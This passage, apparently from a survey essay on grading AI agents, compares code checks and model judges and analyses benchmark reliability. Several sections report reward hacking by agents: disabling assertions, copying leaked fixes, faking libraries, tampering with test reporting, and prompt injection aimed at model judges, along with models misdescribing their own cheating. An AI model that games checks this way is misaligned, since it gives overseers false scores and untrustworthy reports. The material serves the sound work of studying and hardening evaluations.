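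Two experts also reviewed 195 of the agents' submissions and upheld every verdict. They initially disagreed on three of the 30 submissions that both examined, because the descriptions were ambiguous. The 195 submissions came from only 39 tasks, and a faulty test could affect every submission for its task, so the result is compatible with faults in as many as 7% or 8% of tasks. If the submissions were independent, finding no errors would suggest an error rate below about 1.5%.

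The experiment also measured what weaker tests would have missed. Some of the hidden tests check a single function or a small part of the game. Others run a full session, often with several players connected to a server. A player's health might be correct on the server, for example, but never reach the other players' screens. Of the 493 submissions that passed all the smaller tests, 209 failed a full-session test. Without those tests, the four highest-scoring agents would have had these results:

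| Agent | All tests | Without full-session tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 46.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 34.5% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 33.6% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 31.8% | 52.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 would have moved from fourth place to second. If the full set of tests is right, the weaker set has a false-pass rate of 23/75 = 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 18/72 = 0.25 for GPT-5.5 (high). This is the problem from the start of the section with real agents, except that a differs between them instead of b. (The differences among these four agents on the full tests are small enough to be due to chance.)

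Of the 110 tasks, 43 were not solved by any agent. Each agent had only one attempt at each task, so this is weaker evidence of a fault than 100 failures by the same model, and the reference solutions pass. La and colleagues describe two of the unsolved tasks in detail. In one, the server and the players must have the same randomly generated map, and in ten of the eleven submissions they did not. In the other, five agents passed nine of the ten tests but failed the one that plays a two-round match. In six submissions, that test detected a player's machine starting a pause that only the server may start. These look like real mistakes by the agents.

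## What happens when an agent aims at the check instead of the task?

A gap in a check may do little harm while agents are only trying to do the task. ComtradeBench's original grader gave nearly full marks to invented records, but an agent that downloaded the real data had no reason to invent any. The gap matters much more once an agent looks for it. Researchers call it reward hacking, or gaming, when an agent gets the score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure.

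Agents often work on the machine that later runs the grader. If a flight-booking agent could write to the file where the harness records the score, it could pass without booking a flight. A trick that works once on a deterministic check keeps working, and anyone can read the code of a public benchmark. Training may make this worse. If a training environment built from an old software bug accidentally contains the real fix, copying the fix earns as much reward as working it out.

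Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, argues that models have learned this habit. Gui gave nine models 20 repair tasks from large open-source projects, in an environment with no network and no trace of the later fix. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway, mostly on the harder tasks, though Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Gui's explanation is plausible, but transcripts can't show where a habit came from. Gui also counts some common commands, such as listing installed libraries, among the most serious attempts.

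### Gaming, leakage and cheating by developers

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the benchmark implements the task. An agent can do this without intending to cheat. On SWE-bench Verified, some models gamed the grader by disabling assertions that blocked them. Others downloaded a newer version of the software that already contained the fix, which Hamin and Edelman call solution contamination.

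Leakage of this kind is largely the benchmark's fault. NetArena, a benchmark for managing computer networks, published 5,000 questions from one of its sections together with their answers. An agent that reads a file nobody told it to avoid hasn't clearly broken a rule, but its score is as uninformative as if it had.

A developer can also cheat without the model's help, for example with a scaffold that alters the tests before the model starts. It can be hard to tell from a score who was responsible. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 reportedly scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from fixes in the project's history. The score alone doesn't show whether its developers knew.

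### BenchJack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool called BenchJack that uses a coding agent to attack benchmarks. It reads the benchmark's code to find where an agent's work enters the grader, looks for flaws there, and then writes and tests an exploit. The exploit must go through the official evaluation and use only information and actions that a model would have in a normal trial. BenchJack looks for eight classes of flaw, which Wang and colleagues drew from past incidents:

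| Class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code that the agent supplies |
| Judge prompt injection | The agent's answer can contain instructions to a model judge |
| Weak string matching | An answer that covers many possibilities passes |
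| Evaluation logic gaps | The check tests something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require |

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported BenchJack's results on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines quite different tests, the exploit worked on less than 90% of tasks.

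Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and the near-perfect scores came from the benchmark-wide flaws. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, an agent's patch could change how the testing software reported its results, so the patch could pass even if the code didn't work.

These figures show what exploits are possible, but they don't show that the published scores on these benchmarks are false, because BenchJack was used only to study each grader's source code. One of the WebArena exploits also seems to be beyond what an agent could do. It replaces both the agent's model and the judge with a prepared program, which a person running the benchmark could set up.

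### What models find when told to look

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) tested more ordinary attackers. In this audit, three models were told to pass the checks on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The models could not see the grader's code, but they succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes, and the models found three ways to fake it.

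Some models solved the task despite their instructions, so a model judge read all 4,848 passing transcripts and classed 75% as exploits. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

The total is less certain. Several of the same researchers had published an earlier count in June, in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026). It attributed the same number of successful attacks to 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%. The difference in exploitable tasks comes entirely from the Terminal-Bench family, where the benchmarks overlap and the number depends on how one removes duplicates.

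### How often ordinary runs do it

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that all five models in its hacking tests tried to cheat in some trials, though nobody had told them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's monitor may have missed some attempts. Hamin and Edelman, who studied older evaluations, counted only successful cheating and found it in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of transcripts, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating.

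Rates of reward hacking can be far higher when the answer is easy to find. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a model audit 731 SWE-bench Pro trials by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that 63% of the successful trials came from retrieving the known fix. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when it had no access to the project history or most of the internet. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool, but Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

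The share of copied solutions is a poor estimate of how much a score is inflated. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were copied, that is about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1), yet its score fell by only 14 points. It could apparently solve most of these tasks itself when it had to. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from another run of the benchmark, in which a leading model passed 351 tasks by copying the reference solution. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them.

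How often a model cheats depends heavily on the setting, so I would distrust any single "cheating rate". Opus 4.8 made no attempt to find leaked fixes in Gui's sealed environment, but it retrieved most of its SWE-bench Pro solutions when the web was open. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so an honest agent cannot pass. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 cheated in 60% of finished runs on that benchmark, compared with 22% for Claude Fable 5.

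Instructions reduce cheating less than one might expect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classed 57.1% of submissions as reward hacking. A warning against solutions that wouldn't generalise lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. Wording can still matter a lot. When *CheatBench* (2026) changed one sentence in a chess task to ask for a demonstration of ability against "other players" instead of a win against the best chess programs, cheating fell sharply.

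### Keeping the grader and the answers out of reach

The most direct defence is to grade the agent's work in an environment the agent has never had access to. Dan and colleagues save the agent's changes as a patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the project in a clean container, and run the tests there. FDE-Bench's replay grading uses the same idea. During the trial, the agent can reach only the server that runs its model.

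Some agents that couldn't download a software library made a fake one outside their patch. Their work passed in the original container but failed in the clean one, which didn't have the fake library. A clean container can't catch a fake library inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues also search the patches for them.

Hiding the checks also helps. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5 successfully attacked the original graders in 69.9% of trials when it couldn't see their code and in 99.3% when it could. But agents may find ways to uncover hidden checks. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

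Reference answers are harder to withhold because other researchers need them to check the benchmark. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that developers consider sharing answers only on request. That doesn't help with SWE-bench, whose answers are public bug fixes that a model may also have seen in training.

### Attack and repair

Fixing one exploit often leaves another open. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the ten benchmarks, the original exploits almost entirely stopped working, but BenchJack then found new ones. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). On those four, repeated rounds of attack and repair lowered that share from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld within three rounds. The other six benchmarks had deeper problems, such as running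 the agent and the grader in the same process. Zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and a different attacker might still find some.

Zeng and colleagues tested their repairs against different and stronger attackers. Their method first moves the grader to a separate environment. One model then looks for exploits with the grader's code in front of it, and another repairs what it finds. GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, did this work for Terminal-Bench. These are the results when Claude Opus 5 attempted the tasks:

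| Share of trials that passed | Original | Grader separated | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most attacks based on published exploits but hardly affected an attacker that could read the code. Repairs helped against that attacker, though nearly two-thirds of its attacks still worked. Repeating the cycle of attack and repair was important because each repair changed what the attacker tried next. In one task, the attacker first replaced the tests, then tampered with the software that compared the results, and later skipped the tests.

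### Do repairs reject honest solutions?

A low attack rate means little without a success rate for honest work. Wang and colleagues report only attack rates in their main results for the repair loop. Zeng and colleagues accept a repair only if another model finds it reasonable, known good solutions still pass, and a model that has seen neither the grader nor the reference solution can still solve the task. Without these safeguards, the pass rate for ordinary attempts fell to 71.2%, so the repairs were rejecting a lot of honest work.

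Even with the safeguards, there may be some downside. On SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Part of that drop could come from removing false passes, because the ordinary rate includes any passes the model got by gaming the original grader.

Zhong and colleagues checked their KernelBench repairs only against the reference solution. Their repair loop reduced the success rate of published exploits from 62% to 0%, but it also blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code that the reference solution never used. Dan and colleagues used people for this check when they revised task instructions. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a new solution from the revised text, and they accepted the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

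### Detecting gaming after a trial

Code can detect gaming if the designer plants the opportunity. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) hid solutions and bugs in text games and recorded whenever an agent used one. Across twelve models, agents did so in an average of 17.2% of trajectories. This method reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts but can't detect shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

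For those, someone has to read the transcripts, usually with a model's help. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested such a detector by inserting correct answers into transcripts it had already cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 answers that had no supporting work and only 2 of 45 that the agent's code had actually produced. Asking the agent is less reliable. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

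Evaluators must decide how to score trials in which they catch an agent cheating. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded the trials with cheating, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

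Using a model to read transcripts brings back a weakness that code doesn't have, because the transcripts can contain instructions to the model. WebArena's original code and model graders could both be manipulated. The code accepted a long list of likely answers as if it were the right answer, and the model judge received the agent's answer with nothing separating it from the judge's own instructions.

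## How do model judges compare with code on the same runs?

Most benchmarks use either code or a model judge, so comparing their scores reveals little about the graders. For a fair comparison, researchers run the agents once, keep the records, and have both graders score the same trials. If people also label some of the trials, researchers can tell which grader was wrong when the two disagree on those.

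### Four graders for customer service

Im did this with 2,160 trials from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. Two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four setups. Three of the setups added a model that reviewed the agent's database changes before they took effect.

Four automatic graders then scored every trial. One was the benchmark's own code, which compares the final database with the reference state. Another was a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which read the conversation and the tool calls but had neither the reference state nor the company's policy. Im also ran the same judge with the policy added. The last grader was Im's minimal two-fact check, which has four possible outcomes:

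| | The agent changed the database | The agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The task calls for a change | Correct action (pass) | Missed action (fail) |
| The task calls for no change | Premature commitment (fail) | Correct refusal (pass) |

"Correct action" is a generous name, because an agent that cancels the wrong booking gets it too.

The judge graded each trial twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's code on only 56.2% of trials. It passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that the code failed, and it failed 17 that the code passed.

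By these counts, the judge passed 95.6% of all trials and the code passed 53.4%. A judge that passed every trial without reading it would have agreed with the code 53.4% of the time, three points less than the actual judge did. The judge's high pass rate could also explain much of its high repeat rate. If it had passed trials at random at about the same rate, two readings would still have matched roughly nine times in ten.

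### Which grader was right?

To settle the disagreements, Im and a colleague from the same company independently labelled 120 of the trials. They could see the policy, the conversation and the database changes, but not the reference state or any grader's verdict. They answered three questions about each trial: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They then resolved their differences in a meeting. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 trials. The bottom row comes from Im's figures for a rule that always answers "yes".

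| Grader | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about the database | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench's code | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Two-fact check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 52.1% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 49.6% |
| Passing everything | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | – |

On the first question, people counted 56.8% of trials as successes. Combining that figure with Im's error counts gives the false-pass rate a and the false-fail rate b. For the judge, a is about 0.92 and b is about 0.03. For the benchmark's code, a is about 0.16 and b is about 0.20. The code is clearly the better grader here, but it still rejects about a fifth of the trials that people accept.

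On policy compliance, no grader did better than assuming that every agent complied. The two annotators also found this question hard, agreeing on 65% of trials at first and 74% after meeting to align their criteria, so the policy column can't be used to rank the graders.

In 11 of the labelled trials, the agent made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a booking that the policy protects. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im suspected that the judge was missing evidence, because the experiment had shortened long transcripts. With complete transcripts, the judge passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it.

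The two-fact check caught all 11, but the definition guaranteed this result. Im counted a trial among the 11 if people judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is what the check detects. A fairer test is the full set of 53 trials in which people judged the decision about the database wrong. The benchmark's code failed 40 of these, the two-fact check 24, and the judge between 6 and 9, depending on what it was given to read. In most of the trials that the two-fact check missed, the agent made a change that the task called for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

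The check also needs a record of whether a change was expected. τ²-bench's reference actions provide one, but companies usually have nothing similar, so Im suggests that they write down whether each type of request should lead to a change. That would work for questions about baggage allowances, which should never lead to one. It would help much less with cancellations, because only some are allowed and the agent misjudged which.

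### Does a better model make a better judge?

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, so Im had two stronger models judge the 120 labelled trials from complete transcripts. The table compares them on the 11 forbidden changes, the 53 wrong decisions and the 55 trials that people found correct in every respect.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct trials failed (of 55) |
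|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Two-fact check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| τ²-bench's code | 0 | 40 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, was much better than the other two when it judged without the policy. It agreed with people on 73.7% of trials about whether the agent had handled the request. That rate is statistically indistinguishable from the two-fact check's and a little below the rate for the benchmark's code.

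Adding the policy made Sol much stricter. It caught almost every wrong decision but also failed 40 of the 55 correct trials, and its agreement with people on the first question fell to 58.0%. Sol would look perfect in a test that covered only forbidden changes.

All three judges come from OpenAI and used similar prompts, so other models might behave differently. But Im cites some independent support, a study by Advani of 9,876 trials from the same benchmark. Judges in that study scored at most 0.65 at telling failed trials from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

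### Web agents and strict rules

Benchmark code looks considerably worse in a study of web agents. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trials by four agents on five web benchmarks, including WebArena. Six experts labelled the trials for success, side effects and pointless repetition. The researchers compared 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own rules with these labels.

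Precision is the share of a grader's passes that were real successes, and recall, which equals 1 − b, is the share of real successes that it passed. The rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they marked 44% of successful trials as failures. The judges' precision ranged from 52.5% to 69.8% and their recall from 71.5% to 89.8%.

Which grader is better depends on which error matters more. Lù and colleagues rank graders by precision, largely because a false pass during training teaches the agent a mistake. The rules have the highest precision, but 11 of the 12 judges score higher than the rules on F1, which also counts recall.

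The accuracy of a benchmark score depends on how far the grader's wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of trials. A grader with recall R and precision P then passes 0.30 × R/P of all trials. The rules pass 0.30 × 0.559/0.838 = 20%, and the most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, passes 0.30 × 0.831/0.698 = 36%, so the judge's score is closer to the true rate in this example.

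The success rates on WebArena follow the same pattern:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both automatic graders put Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put it nine points below. The rules failed too many of GPT-4o's successes, and the judge passed too many of Qwen's failures. (Researchers often worry that a judge will favour its own model, but the GPT-4o judge was more generous to Qwen.)

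Many of the rules' mistakes came from comparing text. One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered Acadia National Park but failed because it replied in a full sentence and the rule accepted only the park's name. WebArena Verified has since replaced this kind of matching, and the judges ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so neither the rules nor the judges in the study are the best now available.

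The judges often went wrong by accepting the agent's own account. One task asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge credited it with a purchase.

Judges were particularly poor at spotting side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. Comparing databases would settle many such cases.

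### Phone agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found a smaller gap with newer judges. They collected 931 trials by agents operating Android phones, with tasks from six benchmarks, and had people label each trial. They then tested 30 judges, pairing each of six prompting methods with each of five models. The judges agreed with the human labels on 76.4% to 90.9% of trials. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% before discussing their disagreements.

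One of the six benchmarks, AndroidWorld, has code that inspects the state of the phone. On its 205 trials, the code agreed with people 94.6% of the time, and the three model judges compared with it agreed 92.2%, 88.8% and 88.8% of the time. The code disagreed with people on 11 trials and the best of these judges on 16.

Code that reads the phone's settings and data avoids the wording problems that hurt WebArena's rules. The judges had to work from screenshots, which don't show everything. An agent may change a setting that is no longer visible at the end, or finish the task midway through the run and then move to another screen. Judges based on GPT-5-mini often marked such trials as failures because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot.

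Whether the errors were mostly false passes or false fails depended on the judge model. Wang and colleagues looked at trials on which at least four of five judging methods were wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of the 48 such trials were false fails. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 were false passes, often on trials where the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "nearest". So not all model judges are lenient like Im's smaller ones, and switching judge models may reverse the bias.

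The researchers also trained a phone agent with rewards from each of four graders. The agent trained with AndroidWorld's code solved 36.8% of the benchmark's 116 tasks, compared with 26.4% to 30.2% for those trained with judges. The comparison somewhat favours the code, because the same code graded the final test.

### When the scripts are the answer key

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* and the phone study, people decided which grader was right. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the verdicts of its own scripts as the truth. It has 100 data-engineering tasks, such as writing a program that combines several tables into a daily report. Each task has its own script, which checks the resulting table and gives points for how the agent worked, for example whether it looked at the data first and tested its output.

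Two models, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored the same work by Claude Opus 4.8 three times, using the scripts' criteria. The scripts gave the work an average of 74.3 out of 100, while GLM gave it 82.1 and DeepSeek 84.4. Meng and colleagues conclude that judges inflate scores and that rule-based grading is irreplaceable.

This result depends partly on treating the scripts' scores as correct. If a script wrongly takes ten points off a correct table and the judge doesn't, the comparison counts ten points of inflation by the judge. Meng and colleagues checked that each script gave the reference solution full marks and a deliberately altered version less. But those tests involve only two known programs, and an agent may write a correct one that resembles neither. Similarly, Lù and colleagues could not have found errors in WebArena's rules if they had used those rules as the answer key.

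Some of the judges' faults are clear even without assuming that the scripts are right. On average, GLM's three scores for the same piece of work had a standard deviation of 6.35 points, compared with 1.99 for DeepSeek and zero for the scripts. On one task, GLM's standard deviation was about 56 points. Both judges also broke their scoring rules, awarding more than 13 points for a criterion about time calculations worth at most 5.

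The scripts also had better evidence, because they checked the output against a live database while the judges only read text. As a result, the judges also scored some good work too low. On a criterion about how one program distributed its data, the script gave the agent all 20 points and the judges gave it no more than 6. The judges inflated scores most on tasks in HiveSQL, a database language, where they gave 81.3 and 82.4 and the scripts gave 65.0.

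All the judged work came from one agent, so the experiment can't show whether judges would have changed the benchmark's leaderboard. If judges add eight to ten points to every agent's score, the ranking stays the same.

### What the judge gets to read

A judge can be wrong because nobody gave it the relevant evidence. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out whether a page existed in a company's internal wiki. The agent replied that it didn't, in a fluent answer that cited a meeting and another page. Two model judges scored the answer out of 1, with Kimi-K2.6 giving it 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 giving it 0.85. Kimi praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity on the day in question.

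The page did exist, and the agent had never opened it. Flynt's code compared the answer with the company's records and gave it 0. It also compared the agent's searches with a list of places the agent should have looked, and the combined score was 0.19.

The judges received only the question and the agent's reply, not the tool calls or the right answer. Comparing the reply with a stored reference answer would also have caught the mistake. Flynt suggests that such failures are common, but the paper reports judges' scores for only this response, so it doesn't show how often they occur.

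A transcript is not enough if it omits the important line. In Im's study, the model that reviewed database changes in advance received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one trial it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status appeared at character 950 of the record. The agent never made the change, so the benchmark's code failed the trial, but the model judge passed it.

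*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes one remedy, making the judge an agent that can look for missing evidence before it decides. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 516 labelled trials in web research, files and databases, and office software. For all but the web research tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state and gave the judge tools to inspect it. The judge could then query a database to see whether a row had changed, whereas an ordinary judge has only the agent's account. For web research, the judge could run its own searches.

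Judges with tools scored 0.13 higher on F1 on average than judges without them, and reached 0.72, but they still made many errors. Their scores aren't comparable with F1 in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, because Shi and colleagues chose different tasks and removed those with short answers that are easy to verify.

Labeling what really happened also took them a lot of work. For files and databases, they started from an existing benchmark's scripts and corrected mistakes by hand. For office software, they started from OSWorld's scripts, which can miss details and unusual cases, and then inspected every trial. A judge with tools is probably most useful where no such script exists.

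### Where judges do well

The studies above mostly use tasks with a result that code can check, which favours code. Nobody can write down the correct final state of a well-designed web page, an entertaining game, an apology to a customer or an explanation of a difficult result. Assertions could check that a button on a web page exists and responds, but not that the layout is pleasant.

*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, and each scenario takes an agent about 90 tool calls. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku and then adds features in later tasks. Code grades whatever has a clear right answer. For games and web pages, one model reads the program and another looks at screenshots and recordings of it running, and the final score is the average of their two scores.

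To test the judges, four experts scored 50 of the tasks with the same criteria. Agreement between the experts and the judges, measured by kappa, was 0.93. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Im's study, the two annotators at first agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84.2% of trials. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa was (0.842 − 0.497)/(1 − 0.497) = 0.69.

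The judges in *AGENCYBENCH* therefore matched experts more closely than Im's two annotators matched each other. This may be partly because Li and colleagues had experts write specific criteria for every task, while Im's annotators had to apply a long policy to a conversation. The figure comes from only 50 tasks. Li and colleagues compared the judges with people, not code, so the figure doesn't show that a judge would beat a script on the same work.

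Judges can also make a benchmark much easier to extend. Meng and colleagues needed experts to write and test a script for each of their 100 tasks. In the phone study, a judge with a single prompt graded 289 tasks across 68 apps, and its best version agreed with people on 90.9% of trials. Adding another task would have required only a new instruction. The advantage is smaller if the judge needs a detailed rubric, as in *AGENCYBENCH*, where 20 people helped to collect the tasks and wrote the criteria.

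| | Code | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a task | Someone writes and tests a check | An instruction may be enough, but a rubric often helps |
| Cost of a verdict | Almost nothing once the environment exists | About 0.3 to 3 cents in Im's study |
| Repeatability | Identical for the same record | From 98.2% repeated verdicts (Im) to swings of many points (Meng and colleagues) |
| Coverage | Results that the designer can specify | Also tone, explanations, appearance and unexpected solutions |
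| Typical false pass | A mistake that no condition covers | An untrue claim that sounds convincing |
| Typical false fail | A valid answer or route that the designer did not expect | A success that the record doesn't show, or a policy read too strictly |

The table's prices are for two readings of a complete transcript, by GPT-4.1 mini at the low end and GPT-5.6 Sol at the high end. Even at 3 cents per trial, judging all 2,160 trials would cost about $65, less than the roughly $88 Im spent on running the agents and the original judge. For a single evaluation, the price of judging is rarely a good reason to choose code. Price matters more in training, where a grader may have to score hundreds of thousands of trials. A judge that inspects the environment costs more, because someone has to restore the final state and the judge makes many calls.

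### Mixed grading

Code and judges tend to make different mistakes, so using both can catch more wrong decisions. Im recommends running the two-fact check alongside a judge but didn't test a combined rule. The published counts allow an estimate for a rule that passes a trial only if both GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy, and the two-fact check pass it. Sol caught 34 of the 53 wrong decisions, and the check would add at least the six forbidden changes that Sol missed, for a total of at least 40. The benchmark's code caught 40. The combined rule would fail between 11 and 13 of the 55 correct trials, compared with 9 for the code.

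That is a good result for a rule that needs no reference state, although the rule still requires information about whether each task calls for a change. The sample was small, and Im chose it partly for disagreements between graders, so the proportions may differ in ordinary use.

Code can also collect evidence for a judge. In the Gomoku scenario, scripts start the game, click on the board and record the screen. The judge looks at the recording, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. *Claw-Eval* (2026) bases its scores on the transcript, the final state, and logs from the services the agent used. If an agent claims to have sent an email, the mail service's log shows whether a request arrived and what it contained.

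Other benchmarks divide the criteria between code and a model judge. In ThinkingBox, code checks the records and the judge answers narrow questions about meaning. For a refund, code could check the amount and the account, while the judge decides whether the agent's message tells the customer when the money will arrive. That question is easier to answer reliably than whether the agent handled the refund well. This division also leaves the arithmetic to code, which would have prevented the scores above the maximum in *DataClawEval*.

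EmailBench, the mail and calendar benchmark by Singh and colleagues, has 258 assertions and 211 rubrics for its 206 tasks. An assertion can check whether a message went to the right person, but a rubric is needed to check whether it answers the question politely. The judge scores the rubrics, so leaving it out would remove a large part of what the benchmark tests.

The designer then has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose an agent writes an excellent reply but sends it to the wrong customer. The code check scores the run 0 and the judge scores it 0.9, for an average of 0.45. An agent that sent the wrong customer a clumsy reply, scored 0.4 by the judge, would average only 0.2, although both agents made the same serious mistake. If the code check has to pass before the judge's score counts, both get 0. This stricter rule makes sense when the check tests something essential, but a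 faulty check can then remove all credit for good work.

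## Why do scores change when the grader is deterministic?

Scores can change even with a deterministic grader because each run of a benchmark produces new records to grade. The simulated customer, the test machine or the grading code may also have changed between runs. GPT-5 scored 58.0% on the airline tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's version of τ²-bench, which is part of its Inspect Evals collection, and 62.5% on the benchmark's official leaderboard. The two setups differ in the number of trials per task and the maximum conversation length, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size.

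### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Two measures describe how it would do in k trials. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k trials succeeds. The second, pass^k, which *τ-bench* introduced, is the probability that all of them do. The estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

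where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

If an agent succeeds in six of eight trials of a task, there are C(8, 3) = 56 possible groups of three trials, and C(6, 3) = 20 of them contain only successes. So pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.36. Because only two trials failed, every group of three includes a success, and pass@3 is 1. Cubing the observed success rate would give 0.42 for pass^3, but that shortcut gives too high a figure on average when there are few trials. A benchmark reports the averages of pass^3 and pass@3 over its tasks.

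Two agents with the same average score can differ a lot on both measures. If one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 0.5. If another has a 50% chance of solving each task, its pass@3 is 0.875 and its pass^3 is 0.125. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds should look at pass^k, because every customer needs a correct refund. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best one may care more about pass@k.

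Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, at two temperature settings. With the same agent and settings, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A temperature of zero did not remove the variation, and under another scaffold it lowered this model's average from 31.4% to 20.4%.

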